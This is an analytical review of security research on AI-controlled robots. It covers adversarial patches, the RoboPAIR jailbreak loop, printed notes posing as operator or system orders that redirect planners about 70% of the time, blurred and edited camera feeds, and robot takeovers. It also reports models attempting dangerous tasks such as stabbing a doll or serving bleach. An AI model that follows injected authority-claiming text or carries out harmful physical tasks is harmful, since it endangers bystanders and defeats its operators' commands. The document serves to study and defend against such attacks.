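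Google's other two models have no public ancestor to attack. An outsider would have to hope that an unrelated model has similar enough features, and the results for PaliGemma on OpenVLA make that look unlikely for this kind of patch. But keeping the ancestor private doesn't stop someone with the weights, such as an insider, from computing a patch directly, and the results for π0 are a reason not to assume that such a patch would fail.

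Some makers may build on a public vision-language model without naming it. Pang and colleagues expect this secrecy to reduce the risk considerably, and their comparison of surrogates supports this, since patches made with the wrong model lost at least two-thirds of their effect. But an attacker could make a patch for each popular model and try them all on a robot she could reach. A maker can run the same test first, and Pang and colleagues suggest keeping a set of patches for each model to check every policy built on it.

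The phantom robot is the easiest of these attacks to try on a closed model, because it requires neither the model's weights nor an ancestor of that model. One of Google's early-access partners could put a second arm, or a life-sized picture of one, in the camera's view and count failures, then repeat the test with a lamp or a coat stand as a control. The result might well differ from those for OpenVLA and π0 in LIBERO, where the scene contains only one arm. Gemini Robotics 2 controls two-armed robots and humanoids, so it must already handle seeing more than one arm.

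## What have tests of closed models that plan for robots shown?

Researchers have made closed models misdirect robots with spoken requests, printed notes and blurred camera images, none of which requires access to the model's weights. When one group showed the same notes to an open planner and two closed ones, the closed ones followed them five to six times as often, so testing only the open planner would have underestimated how well the notes work on the closed ones.

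Most of this evidence is about planners, because outsiders can pay to query them, while companies mostly reserve closed action models for selected partners. None of these tests included Google's action model or a humanoid maker's own policy.

However, the distinction between planner and policy has become less clear. In late 2026, an evaluation company called Robocurve let general-purpose closed models directly choose the movements of two robot arms. Those models were acting as closed policies, although their developers hadn't built them specifically to control robots.

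### Arguing past a refusal

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, 2024) found that robots controlled by language models refused direct requests for harmful actions. They then used RoboPAIR, the automated jailbreak search, to get past the refusals.

RoboPAIR runs several language models in a loop. One sends a request to the robot's model. A second scores how harmful the reply is, and a third scores whether the robot could run the commands in it. The first model uses both scores to write a new request, for up to ten rounds. The third model is needed because an ordinary chatbot jailbreak can produce an alarming plan that calls functions the robot doesn't have, so the robot couldn't carry it out.

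RoboPAIR's search often reached a success rate of 100%, and several simpler methods without a search also did well. RoboPAIR only sends and reads text, so it did not use the weights of Dolphins, NVIDIA's open self-driving model. The same procedure therefore worked on an open model and on the closed OpenAI models in the other two targets, which is an example of method transfer.

This kind of transfer is much easier than the kind an adversarial patch needs, because the search adapts to each new target's replies. The results don't show whether a request found on Dolphins would have worked word for word on either of the others.

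The tests also differed in how close they came to a working robot. For Dolphins, the researchers used seven short driving videos and asked the model for dangerous driving plans. The Go2 robot dog is a commercial product, and the researchers could reach its model only by speaking to it. Robey and colleagues describe the Go2 attack as the first successful jailbreak of a deployed commercial robot. Both robots used OpenAI models that are now old, so the success rates are weak evidence about the closed models of late 2026.

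### Notes on a table

A written note only has to be where the robot's camera can see it, whereas a jailbreak requires a way to talk to the robot. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, August 2026) reports a large test of such notes. In the test, planners had the simple job of putting fruit in a blue basket, vegetables in a green one and everything else in a red one.

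The researchers photographed the table from above in three arrangements, with a different printed note below the baskets each time. They sent each photograph to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, along with one of three versions of the command. Each model returned an item, a basket, a list of steps and a short explanation. They counted an attack as successful if the item and basket matched the note's intended result.

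There were twenty attack notes of four kinds. Some looked like ordinary signs or labels, and some announced a new sorting rule. Others posed as orders from the system, the operator or a safety authority, and the rest simply contradicted the command. A twenty-first note wished the reader a nice day, as a control. The total was

3 models × 3 arrangements × 3 commands × 21 notes × 10 repeats = 5,670 trials

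of which 5,400 used an attack note. The attacks succeeded 1,105 times, or in about 20% of those trials. The friendly note never caused such an error, so the mere presence of writing in the picture doesn't explain the results.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, in percent, averaged over the three commands.

| Kind of note | GPT-4o (closed) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | Qwen3-VL-32B (open) |
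|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign or label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New sorting rule | 6.7 | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| False order from an authority | 72.2 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| Contradiction of the command | 29.1 | 34.9 | 7.3 |
| All twenty notes | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |

The rates in the bottom row depend heavily on which notes the researchers chose to write. Without the five signs that never worked, they would be 36%, 39% and 7%. An attacker who had read the study would use only false orders and could expect to redirect either closed model about 70% of the time under the same conditions.

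There is also less evidence than the number of trials suggests. The researchers used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, so repeating one picture and command ten times adds little. Each model faced only 180 different combinations of note, arrangement and command. Several of the results for false orders are exactly 80%, as they would be if four of the five notes always worked and the fifth never did. The study is better at showing which notes work than at estimating how likely a note is to work.

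The attacks' success rate was highest on all three models when the planner's command stated the whole sorting rule, reaching 41.2% on Gemini and 31.8% on GPT-4o. Notes that announced a new rule worked only with this version of the command. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to overwrite.

No robot moved in these tests, and the worst outcome was a plan to put the wrong object in the wrong basket. Some evidence suggests that attacks using written text also work on a moving machine. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes a test on a small robotic car, where the attacks worked in varying light.

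### What Qwen would have predicted

A researcher who could test only Qwen would find that the notes succeed 5% of the time, and would badly underestimate the danger to robots that use GPT-4o or Gemini. She couldn't correct the error with a single multiplier, because false orders worked almost seven times as often on the closed models as on Qwen, while contradictions worked four to five times as often.

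She would get the order right, though. All three models were most vulnerable to false orders, then to contradictions, then to new rules, and never to plain signs. Her most successful note would also have been a good one to report. It posed as an operator's order to use a different basket, and its average success over the three models was 80%. Since neither closed model can exceed 100%, the note must have worked on Qwen at least about 40% of the time:

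3 × 80% − 2 × 100% = 40%

That single note therefore accounts for at least two-fifths of Qwen's 90 failures. It also worked nearly every time on the closed models.

A researcher who screened notes on Qwen, the open model, would probably have discarded two that often succeeded on the closed models. A note posing as a system update succeeded in only 2% of trials on Qwen, but in 86% on GPT-4o and 68% on Gemini. Another, which claimed that the correct basket was out of service, succeeded in 3%, 89% and 82%, respectively. In these tests, a note's success on the open model was a useful warning about the closed ones, but its failure revealed very little about them, much as a failed patch reveals little about a new policy.

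Some of this error can also arise between two closed models. A note calling for a carrot instead of the fruit always worked on Gemini with two of the three commands but never worked on GPT-4o, so a researcher with access only to GPT-4o would have missed it. Qwen is also only one open model, and another might have followed the notes as readily as GPT-4o did.

The test differs a little from the transfer tests with patches and is closer to a search for a shared weakness, because people wrote the notes without computing them on any surrogate. All three models sometimes treat text in the scene as an order when it claims authority, though Qwen does this much less often.

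### Rejecting a note, or leaving it out

Samarakoon and colleagues looked for the cause in the short explanations that came with the plans, using software to search for words that referred to the note. When an attack succeeded, the explanation mentioned the note 99.9% of the time, typically as overriding the command. When an attack failed, the explanation mentioned and rejected the note in 29.6% of cases for Gemini, 20.2% for Qwen and 11.2% for GPT-4o. The other explanations didn't mention the note.

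The paper concludes that Qwen resists mainly because it pays less attention to text in the scene, and that it follows a note whenever it mentions one. The paper's own figures contradict the second claim. Qwen withstood 1,710 attacks, and 20.2% of those are about 345 explicit rejections, against 90 cases in which it followed the note. So when Qwen mentioned a note, it followed it in

90 / (90 + 345) ≈ 21%

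of cases. The same calculation for the other two models gives a different picture of why they failed more often.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation mentions the note (% of attacks) | 35 | 50 | 24 |
| Model follows the note once it mentions it (%) | 77 | 58 | 21 |

Multiplying the two rows gives roughly the overall success rate. Qwen mentioned notes less often than the closed models and was also much less likely to follow the ones it mentioned. If it had mentioned notes as often as Gemini but followed them at its own rate, the attacks would have succeeded about 10% of the time, far below Gemini's 29%, so inattention can't fully explain Qwen's resistance. However, the models may have mentioned different notes, so the second row doesn't measure only how well each one rejects bad orders.

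An explanation that doesn't mention the note is also hard to interpret. The researchers asked for a brief explanation at the end of the reply, after the item and the basket, so a model could have read the note, given it no weight and left it out. Asking each model to read out any text in the photograph would help to distinguish this from a failure to read the note.

Larger or bolder lettering might defeat a planner that overlooks notes, as the paper warns for Qwen, but it should make less difference to one that reads the notes and disregards them.

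### Three defences and their cost

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences that need no access to the model's weights, so a company that builds a robot on someone else's closed planner could add any of them.

The easiest defence to add is a standing instruction to ignore text in the scene. It cut the attacks' success rate to 0.3% on Gemini and to zero on Qwen, but only to 6.7% on GPT-4o. Half of GPT-4o's remaining failures came from two notes, which still worked every time when the command stated the full sorting rule. A defence that stops nearly all the attacks on one closed model can therefore leave some that work reliably on another.

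Another defense is to ask the same model, in a second query, whether the plan follows the original command. This reduced the attack success rate to 4.1% on GPT-4o, 2.9% on Gemini and zero on Qwen. The second query includes the same photograph, with the note in it, which may be why some attacks succeeded both times.

Masking worked best: software painted over the text in each photograph before the planner received it, and none of the 5,400 attacks succeeded. This result is nearly guaranteed if the software finds every note, and the notes were printed sheets in a standard position. Handwriting, or lettering that blends into a package, might be harder to find. The researchers did not test attacks designed to get past the defences and leave them for future work.

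All three defences left performance on the sorting task unchanged, but sorting plastic fruit doesn't require reading. The researchers acknowledge that a robot handling medicine or kitchen packaging has to read labels. Masking could then remove a safety warning, because the word "bleach" on a bottle may be the only sign in the picture that its contents are unsafe to drink.

### Asking for something dangerous

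Robocurve's tests show how much depends on such signs. The company is a public benefit corporation that offers to evaluate other people's models and robots, according to its launch post on the site of the start-up investor Y Combinator. It therefore has some interest in results that make evaluation look necessary. But it published every trial of its September 2026 test, RoboHarm, with logs and video, which makes the results easier to check.

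RoboHarm used direct requests, not attacks. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that the company asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and an open action model, MolmoAct2, to do five dangerous things with a pair of robot arms, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster. Each model received each instruction 20 times. In all 20 trials, Fable refused to stab a baby doll. On the other four tasks, Fable and Astra together made an attempt in 158 of 160 trials.

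The robots of 2024 had refused direct requests, but those requests were quite different from the later ones, so the comparison doesn't show that closed models have become less careful. RoboPAIR's tasks included detonating a bomb and colliding with people, while an instruction to put a screwdriver in a toaster doesn't mention harm, so a model has to work out the danger from the objects. Of the later tasks, only the doll task had an instruction that named a violent act, but it was also the only one with a human-like target, so it is unclear which of the two made Fable refuse.

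### When the camera is blurred

In November, Robocurve ran RoboSpoof, a test of what happens when a model can't see the danger. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives the fullest press account of the test. The five models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each controlled a real two-armed robot by choosing a movement, receiving new pictures from three cameras and then choosing the next one.

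The five tasks included stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll, mixing bleach with ammonia, and serving someone a drink from a bottle of bleach. The containers were empty and the electrical socket had no power. Each model attempted each task 12 times under three conditions. The researchers gave it the original pictures, blurred versions, or versions edited so that the doll became an apple, the toaster became a pot and the chemicals had drink labels. The real objects stayed in place.

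ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports dangerous attempts in 81 of 300 trials with the original pictures (27%), 263 of 300 with blurred ones (88%) and 291 of 300 with edited ones (97%).

The last figure is the least surprising, though it has attracted attention. A model that is shown an apple and agrees to stab it hasn't misjudged anything, and a person watching the same video would probably agree too. This condition mainly shows that the models rely on their camera feeds. It also assumes a powerful attacker, since changing the video between the camera and the model normally requires access to the robot's software or network. Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) says that such manipulation needs no break-in, which is true of a dirty lens or a false label on a real bottle, but not of editing the video to replace a doll with an apple.

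The result for blurred pictures is more worrying, because blurring adds no false information and a smeared lens could cause it by accident. Most of the models carried on when blurring left them with less evidence that a task was dangerous. In the knife task, they tried to stab the doll in 85% of blurred trials, though most of them refused when the picture was clear.

The models behind the 88% average differed widely. Gemini made an attempt in 27 of its 60 blurred trials (45%), which leaves 236 attempts in 240 trials (98%) for the other four. With edited pictures, Gemini made an attempt in 85% of trials and the other four in every one. Two closed models can evidently respond very differently to the same poor picture, so no single open model could have predicted both. RoboSpoof included no open model, so it can't show how well one would have predicted the closed models' responses.

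George Pappas, one of RoboPAIR's developers, argues in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that robots need to judge when a room's contents make a reasonable request dangerous. RoboSpoof suggests that this judgement fails when the room is hard to see. Masking text could cause the same failure on a smaller scale. Every model served the drink when the bleach had a false label, and painting over the label would also remove the warning.

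Testing the models on harmless tasks with blurred cameras would make the result clearer. If they attempt nearly all of those too, the models simply don't stop when visibility is poor, and the blur hasn't defeated a safety mechanism in particular. The remedy would then be a general rule to pause when visibility is poor. If the blur makes them attempt fewer harmless tasks but no fewer dangerous ones, the result would need a different explanation.

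The percentages measure how often the models attempted a task, as judged by a separate AI model. They aren't accident rates, because nobody checked where the objects ended up. They also depend on the set-up. In RoboHarm, Fable and Astra attempted 177 of 200 dangerous tasks (88.5%) with clear pictures, while the five models in RoboSpoof attempted 27%. The tasks differed, and Arab 48 indicates that the RoboSpoof models were instructed not to do harmful things, so comparing the two tests can't show whether closed models became safer between September and November.

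### Policies that have no way to refuse

RoboHarm's open model, MolmoAct2, never refused an instruction. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* reports the researchers' explanation that it has no mechanism for refusing in words. It completed only six of its 100 trials, which Robocurve attributes to a lack of ability. MolmoAct2 would therefore rank as the safest of the three models by completed harm alone, but the least safe by refusals alone. Neither ranking reveals much about how it would treat a dangerous instruction if it could decline.

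The same difficulty affects text attacks on open VLAs. Samarakoon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jones and colleagues, who adapted chatbot jailbreak methods and gained complete control over robots run by VLAs. But a policy such as OpenVLA responds to every instruction with a movement, so an attacker has no refusal to overcome and only has to find words that produce the desired movement. This may be a serious weakness, but RoboPAIR exploited a different one, even though both attacks work through text.

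A closed action model may have an extra barrier. Google says that Gemini Robotics 2.5 can refuse dangerous instructions and ask a person for help, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. If so, an attacker who wants the robot to do something openly dangerous has to get past the refusal and then produce the right movement. Tests on OpenVLA can inform only the second step. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail at its job, for example by dropping a bowl, may not trigger a refusal because the attack doesn't require a dangerous instruction.

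π0.5 would be a more useful open model for studying refusal, because it writes a subtask in words before it moves. A researcher could train it to write a refusal there and then test whether edited instructions, notes or patches suppress it. She would be studying a refusal of her own making, but she could at least see which part of the model an attack had changed.

### Images computed on open models

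RoboPAIR's requests, the printed notes and Robocurve's edited pictures all work without an image computed on another model, so they are poor evidence about adversarial patches, the subject of most research on open policies. A closed planner might obey a printed order but be unaffected by a patch from OpenVLA, or ignore every note but still lose track of a bowl when the patch is in view.

In related research, computed images have transferred poorly between unrelated models. In the study of website-operating agents discussed earlier, an image built on one model usually worked on that model's newer version, but it worked in at most 23.8% of attempts on other model families. Patches built on PaliGemma affected OpenVLA no more than random noise did. These results suggest that a patch built on an open model would have little effect on an unrelated closed planner, though neither result came from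 testing a closed planner. The group at UC Santa Cruz plans to compare misleading text with visual-noise attacks, which would help show whether text or noise is more dangerous to the same robot.

A basic version of the patch test would take little work, because most of the patches already exist and any developer can query the planner. Researchers could paste existing patches from OpenVLA and Prismatic-7B into photographs of a table, send them to Gemini Robotics ER 2 and ask where the bowl is. Random patches of the same size would be the control. If the existing patches produced more errors than the random ones, they would be interfering with a closed model's vision, which none of the tests on open policies has shown. If they didn't, the action models in the same family would remain untested, since a planner can locate the bowl correctly while a different model moves the arm to the wrong place.

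## What else in a commercial robot decides whether an attack works?

In LIBERO, the simulated arm more or less carries out the movements the policy outputs. A commercial robot usually has other software and hardware between the policy and the motors, which can block a dangerous movement or make it gentler. These layers are better at preventing injuries than at helping the robot finish its task, so a patch could still make a well-protected robot useless. Attackers can also get in through other parts of the robot, and several takeovers of commercial robots didn't involve fooling a policy.

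### One wrong movement, followed to the motors

Suppose a humanoid is putting a watering can on a shelf, and a patch on the shelf makes its policy send the arm 30 centimetres too far to the left. Several parts of the robot could affect what happens next.

| Part of the robot | What it could do about the error | Present in LIBERO attack tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Several cameras | give the policy a view without the patch | only for policies that use them |
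| Joint sensors | give the arm's true position | only for policies that receive them |
| Planner | notice the failure, then stop or retry | no separate planner |
| Speed and force limits | make a collision gentler | not part of the score |
| Collision checks | block a path into a known obstacle | no |
| Remote supervisor | stop the robot or take over | no |

*CLIFT* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that runs Google's closed on-device action model. The robot's regular and wide-angle cameras are both in its head, so a patch in front of one will usually be in front of the other. A wrist camera would give a more independent view, but a second view helps only if the policy has learned to rely on it when the first is misleading. π0 uses several cameras, but Tae and Lee's patch on the gripper still made it fail nearly every task.

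The G1's policy also receives the positions of the upper-body joints, the tilt of the torso and the robot's height above the ground. These readings can't locate the shelf, but a robot maker could use them for the check described earlier, which compares the camera images with the joint readings. Google DeepMind's model card for its current on-device model lists joint readings as an input but doesn't mention such a check.

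The policy in *CLIFT* outputs 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and plans again only after the robot has finished that movement. OpenVLA, at six movements a second, would use nine or ten new images in that time. At a quarter of a metre per second, the G1's arm would travel 40 centimetres before the policy could correct an error, which is more than enough to complete the wrong movement.

A separate learned controller turns the policy's output into commands for every joint. That output gives target angles for the arms and hands, a walking velocity and a direction to face, and the controller keeps the robot balanced while following them. The controller might well keep the G1 upright when the arm swings left, but it wouldn't bring the arm back, because the wrong angles are now its target.

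Google's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, would have no reason to refuse this task, since putting a watering can on a shelf is harmless. It could still notice that the can had missed the shelf. Hansen and Xu report that it now uses raw video to detect spills, slips and misalignments during a task. In their test of how well it could locate a key event in a video, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. The error is large compared with a movement that lasts 1.6 seconds, although it doesn't measure reaction time. The planner is probably more useful for ordering another attempt, but the patch would still be on the shelf and may spoil that attempt in the same way.

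Limits on speed and force apply whatever caused the error. Google DeepMind's card recommends adding low-level controllers for force, balance and collision-free motion, along with safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. The benefit of a speed limit is easy to calculate:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

An arm with a moving mass of 5 kilograms carries 2.5 joules of kinetic energy at one metre per second and a sixteenth of that, about 0.16 joules, at a quarter of the speed. Limiting the speed reduces the energy of a blow, but it doesn't stop the robot from putting the can in the wrong place. The right limit also depends on what the robot is holding, because a speed that is safe for an empty hand may not be safe for one holding a knife. The survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same action can be safe in one physical state and hazardous in another.

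A collision check would stop the arm from hitting a post, but not from moving into empty space to the left of the shelf. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists several research systems that check commands before a robot carries them out. Safety Chip compares proposed actions with rules about their timing or order, blocks violations and prompts the model to try again. CORE uses vision to identify safety regions and filters the controller's commands accordingly. A patch that corrupts the policy's vision might also corrupt a visual check, especially if both use similar encoders. A check based on a laser scanner or a fixed map of the room would be harder to defeat with a printed pattern.

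A remote supervisor would probably recognise the mistake immediately if she were watching. But she may be responsible for several robots, and her command has to travel over a network, so she might only be able to prevent the next bad movement. That may be enough for slow tasks.

LIBERO would count a run as a failure if the G1 missed the shelf harmlessly, but as a success if it hit a bystander and then put the can in the right place. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) criticises existing evaluations for treating safety as robustness, occasional collision avoidance or a check of the final state. It proposes a benchmark with 66 base scenarios that also covers what happens during a run, and reports that unsafe successes remain common. A published attack success rate can therefore exaggerate the physical danger on a robot with good limits, or miss danger in runs that count as task successes.

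### What Google reports about its own layers

Google's safety tests mostly concern the planner, and the results come from Google itself. According to *Towards Agentic Robots*, Google tested an earlier Gemini Robotics model with ASIMOV, its family of robot safety benchmarks, and added written principles and safety training.

With Gemini Robotics 2, Google introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for planners that direct an action model. Parada says it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls (requests for other software to do something, such as move the arm), predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that it covers enforcing safety constraints and monitoring the robot's surroundings.

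Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 outperformed its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models in separate tests of following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. In their trials, ER 2 stopped a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear. This could help after a patch attack, because the planner can stop a badly moving arm near a person without identifying the cause. Google's announcements don't mention testing this stopping behavior with adversarial patches in view, so its reliability during an attack is unknown.

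Google doesn't present these abilities as a substitute for conventional safety equipment. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a Google DeepMind document that discusses version 1.5, cautions that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the newer planner's model card, Google DeepMind tells users not to use the models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare or transport. The on-device model's card lists collision rates and motion quality among the metrics Google tracked on specific robots, but it reports only how often the model completed its tasks.

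*Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes but rarely all in the same place. The comparison works well if the layers fail independently. Suppose a planner, a collision check and a force limit each miss one dangerous movement in ten. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. If the planner and the collision check use the same camera, and one patch makes both fail, only the force limit remains and the chance rises to one in ten. These numbers are invented, but they show why a robot maker should care more about whether two layers share a camera than about how many layers there are.

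Ma and colleagues go further and argue that safe parts may not make a safe system, because small errors can grow as they pass between perception, decisions and movement. This is plausible for a robot that keeps acting on its own mistakes, but they don't show that errors usually grow. For example, a force limit caps the damage from a wrong command however the error began.

Robot makers can also use a model beyond the conditions its developer tested. Google evaluated On-Device 2 mainly on standing two-armed robots, and according to its model card, the evaluation didn't cover the risks of mobile platforms or whole-body control. The humanoid in *CLIFT* also walks, using a separate lower-level controller. Google tells prospective testers that it hasn't tried its models on every robot and that safe use is their responsibility. Two robots with the same closed model may therefore respond very differently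 to the same patch, even if the model makes the same mistake on both.

### Stickers on real traffic signs

Researchers have measured the difference between fooling a model and fooling a product most thoroughly in cars. Many new cars use a camera and closed software to recognise traffic signs, and researchers can rent or borrow the cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed limit signs. However, results from one vehicle are weak evidence about others, and the two later commercial tests reviewed in a larger study each covered only one vehicle model.

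That study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. (Its lead researcher, Ningfei Wang, is not the Wang who led the first patch attacks on OpenVLA.) The researchers tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States.

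The researchers chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to stop software from detecting a sign. Each had already transferred between academic models in physical tests. Nobody had released the code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks. On the models they were built for, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), SIB 84.5% (originally 60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (originally 98.8%). Flaws in the rebuilt attacks therefore probably don't explain the results on the cars.

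Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, with one car doing both. That makes five pairs of car and sign. The group built each attack on two open detection models, so the number of combinations was

3 attacks × 2 surrogates × 5 pairs = 30

They drove each combination three times. Only two of the 30 worked (6.67%), compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

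| Attack | Transfer rate between academic models (%) | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9 | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1 | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8 | 0 of 10 |

The attack with the best academic results never worked, while the attack with the worst results succeeded on a real car in all three runs. With only three attacks, this reversal could be a coincidence, but it is a good reason not to rely on academic rankings to identify the most dangerous attack. Both successes were against the same car's stop sign recognition. They also depended on the surrogate, because the same attack failed on that car when the researchers built it on the other open model.

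The overall rate of 6.67% is a poor guide to any particular car, because all the successes came from the vulnerable car's stop signs, where two of six combinations worked. The researchers estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the estimate includes all the sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four.

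### Cars that remember signs

The results are not fully comparable with academic ones. Earlier studies mostly counted the share of camera frames in which the attack worked, whereas the car study counted whether the dashboard displayed the right sign when the driver needed it. This difference matters because the researchers found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after it left the camera's view.

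To test this, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, then hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds. When they drove past the sign's former position, three cars still responded as if it were there. Ordinary tracking software typically discards an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, since one detection is enough. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that doesn't exist has to succeed only once. If there are n such moments and the attack works at each with probability p, independently, then

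chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack works half the time at each of five moments, it has a 3.1% chance of hiding a sign, which requires success at all five, and a 96.9% chance of creating one, which requires success only once. Scoring each frame separately would give 50% in both cases. Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for memory and found that some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model.

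The researchers suggest that memory is one major reason the attacks did so badly on the cars, but their own results don't fit that explanation very well. The one car without memory also resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the only car that the attacks defeated had memory for stop signs. Memory may have helped against some attacks, especially on the speed limit signs, but something else must have protected the car without it. That car's closed vision model may have differed too much from the surrogates.

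The test conditions may also have made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a road. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 miles per hour, starting about 50 metres from the sign, so each approach took about 22 seconds. At 25 miles per hour, it would take less than five seconds. A slow car has more time to get one clear view of the sign, although a faster one might get a blurrier picture of the sticker.

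### Where a robot arm differs

A car can safely remember where a stop sign is because the sign doesn't move, but a bowl moves whenever the robot or somebody else picks it up, so its remembered position soon becomes wrong. A robot arm could still remember the position for a few seconds while a patch obscures its view, but it must first have seen the bowl clearly, and a patch on the table may be in view from the start.

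The cars' sign recognition is also easier to separate from the rest of the driving. The researchers judged an attack by what the dashboard displayed and didn't measure whether the car or driver then did anything dangerous. A VLA has no equivalent display to show whether it has recognised a bowl before it moves the arm.

Whether an attack on an arm resembles hiding a sign or creating one depends on the harm. To stop a robot from ever finishing its task, the attacker has to spoil every attempt, as in the first formula. To make it knock over a glass, she has to succeed only once. A planner that orders retries therefore helps with the first problem but can make the second worse. If each attempt has a 20% chance of knocking over the glass, independently of the others, the chance over five attempts is

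1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The attempts wouldn't be independent, because the patch stays in place. But the example shows why a maker shouldn't judge a retry feature only by how many tasks it keeps from failing.

The car study is most useful to robotics as an example of how to test a closed product. It shows that an attack built on an open model can work perfectly on one product and fail on another, and that the rest of the system changes what counts as success. Its 6.67% figure is not a sound estimate for robot arms, because the task and the attacks are different.

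### Taking over a robot without fooling its policy

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth service that connects Unitree's robots to Wi-Fi. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots shared built-in encryption keys and didn't properly check the data they received, so someone within Bluetooth range could gain full control of a robot's computer. A compromised robot could then spread the attack to others nearby.

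The G1 is also the humanoid in *CLIFT*. An intruder who controlled its computer might be able to replace the commands from Google's model, or switch the model off, instead of deceiving it. No experiment on OpenVLA or π0 could have revealed this flaw, which even a G1 with a perfectly robust policy would have had.

At the GEEKCon security event in Shanghai in December 2025, DARKNAVY researchers took over a Unitree humanoid by speaking to it. Press reports attributed this to a flaw in the robot's voice agent, which uses a language model. The researchers then used that robot to take over a second one that had no network connection, and the demonstration ended with a robot striking a mannequin. The voice agent seems to have been a way into the robot's other software, whereas in RoboPAIR the attacker persuaded a planner to misuse functions it already had. Training the model to refuse harmful requests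 might make such an entry harder, but restricting what the agent can access would limit the damage even if an attacker persuaded it.

The difference between the model and the software around it is clearer in a smaller robot, the Reachy Mini Lite, a tabletop robot that talks using a language model in the cloud. Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*. They first typed eleven requests, worded like speech, to try to make the model reveal or ignore its instructions, use tools without permission or accept a false identity, and all eleven failed.

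They then changed the model's instructions through the robot's settings page, which was open to other devices on the same Wi-Fi network and required no password. This worked by both routes they tested, from the computer that ran the robot and from another device. The change took less than two seconds and remained after a restart. The model had no chance to refuse, because the attackers' text arrived as its legitimate instructions.

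The visible effect was mild, as the robot answered in French in one test and Spanish in the other. Akingbola and colleagues warn that an attacker could instead spy through the robot's camera and microphone, or have the robot manipulate people who trust it. They didn't demonstrate either, and a small robot that mainly moves its head can't do much physical damage. They scored the severity at 6.5 out of 10, which counts as medium, because the attack gave complete control over the instructions but wasn't shown to steal data or cause a loss of service.

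The comparison shows that an attacker can bypass a model's defences entirely. The eleven failed requests don't show that the model is secure, because the researchers wrote them by hand and didn't run an automated search like RoboPAIR. The group also surveyed 59 public repositories and found the same missing password check in 10 of the 11 relevant applications whose source code they could verify. These were developers' projects, so the result doesn't measure how many commercial robots have the flaw.

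### Are attacks on the policy a minor part of the risk?

These takeovers are a good reason to think that attacks on learned policies are currently a minor part of the risk. The Unitree flaw gave an intruder control of the whole robot, while most adversarial patches only make a policy fail. It also worked across several robot models without requiring a suitable surrogate. A thief or vandal would presumably prefer an open Bluetooth connection to months of research on a closed vision encoder.

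Counting known takeovers may understate the policy risk, though. Researchers can buy a Unitree robot and inspect its software, but few can test a closed action model, so they have had fewer chances to find weaknesses in those models. Many robots also don't yet depend on a learned policy for their movements, so there is no such policy for a patch to attack. The lack of policy attacks on these robots is weak evidence that robots that do depend on one are secure.

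A company can often fix an ordinary software flaw, such as a missing password check, with one update, while a weakness in a policy may remain after retraining. Suppose ordinary software flaws cause 90 incidents a year and policy attacks cause 10. If better security cuts the first number to 10, policy attacks go from a tenth of the total to half without becoming more common. Their small share today is therefore a poor reason to ignore them, especially for robots that will be in use for years.

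Weak software security can also make policy attacks easier. An intruder who takes over a robot with an on-device model may be able to copy the weights, unless the maker has protected them well. She could then use the weights to build an adversarial patch that she could use on other robots, including ones whose Bluetooth flaw the maker has since fixed.

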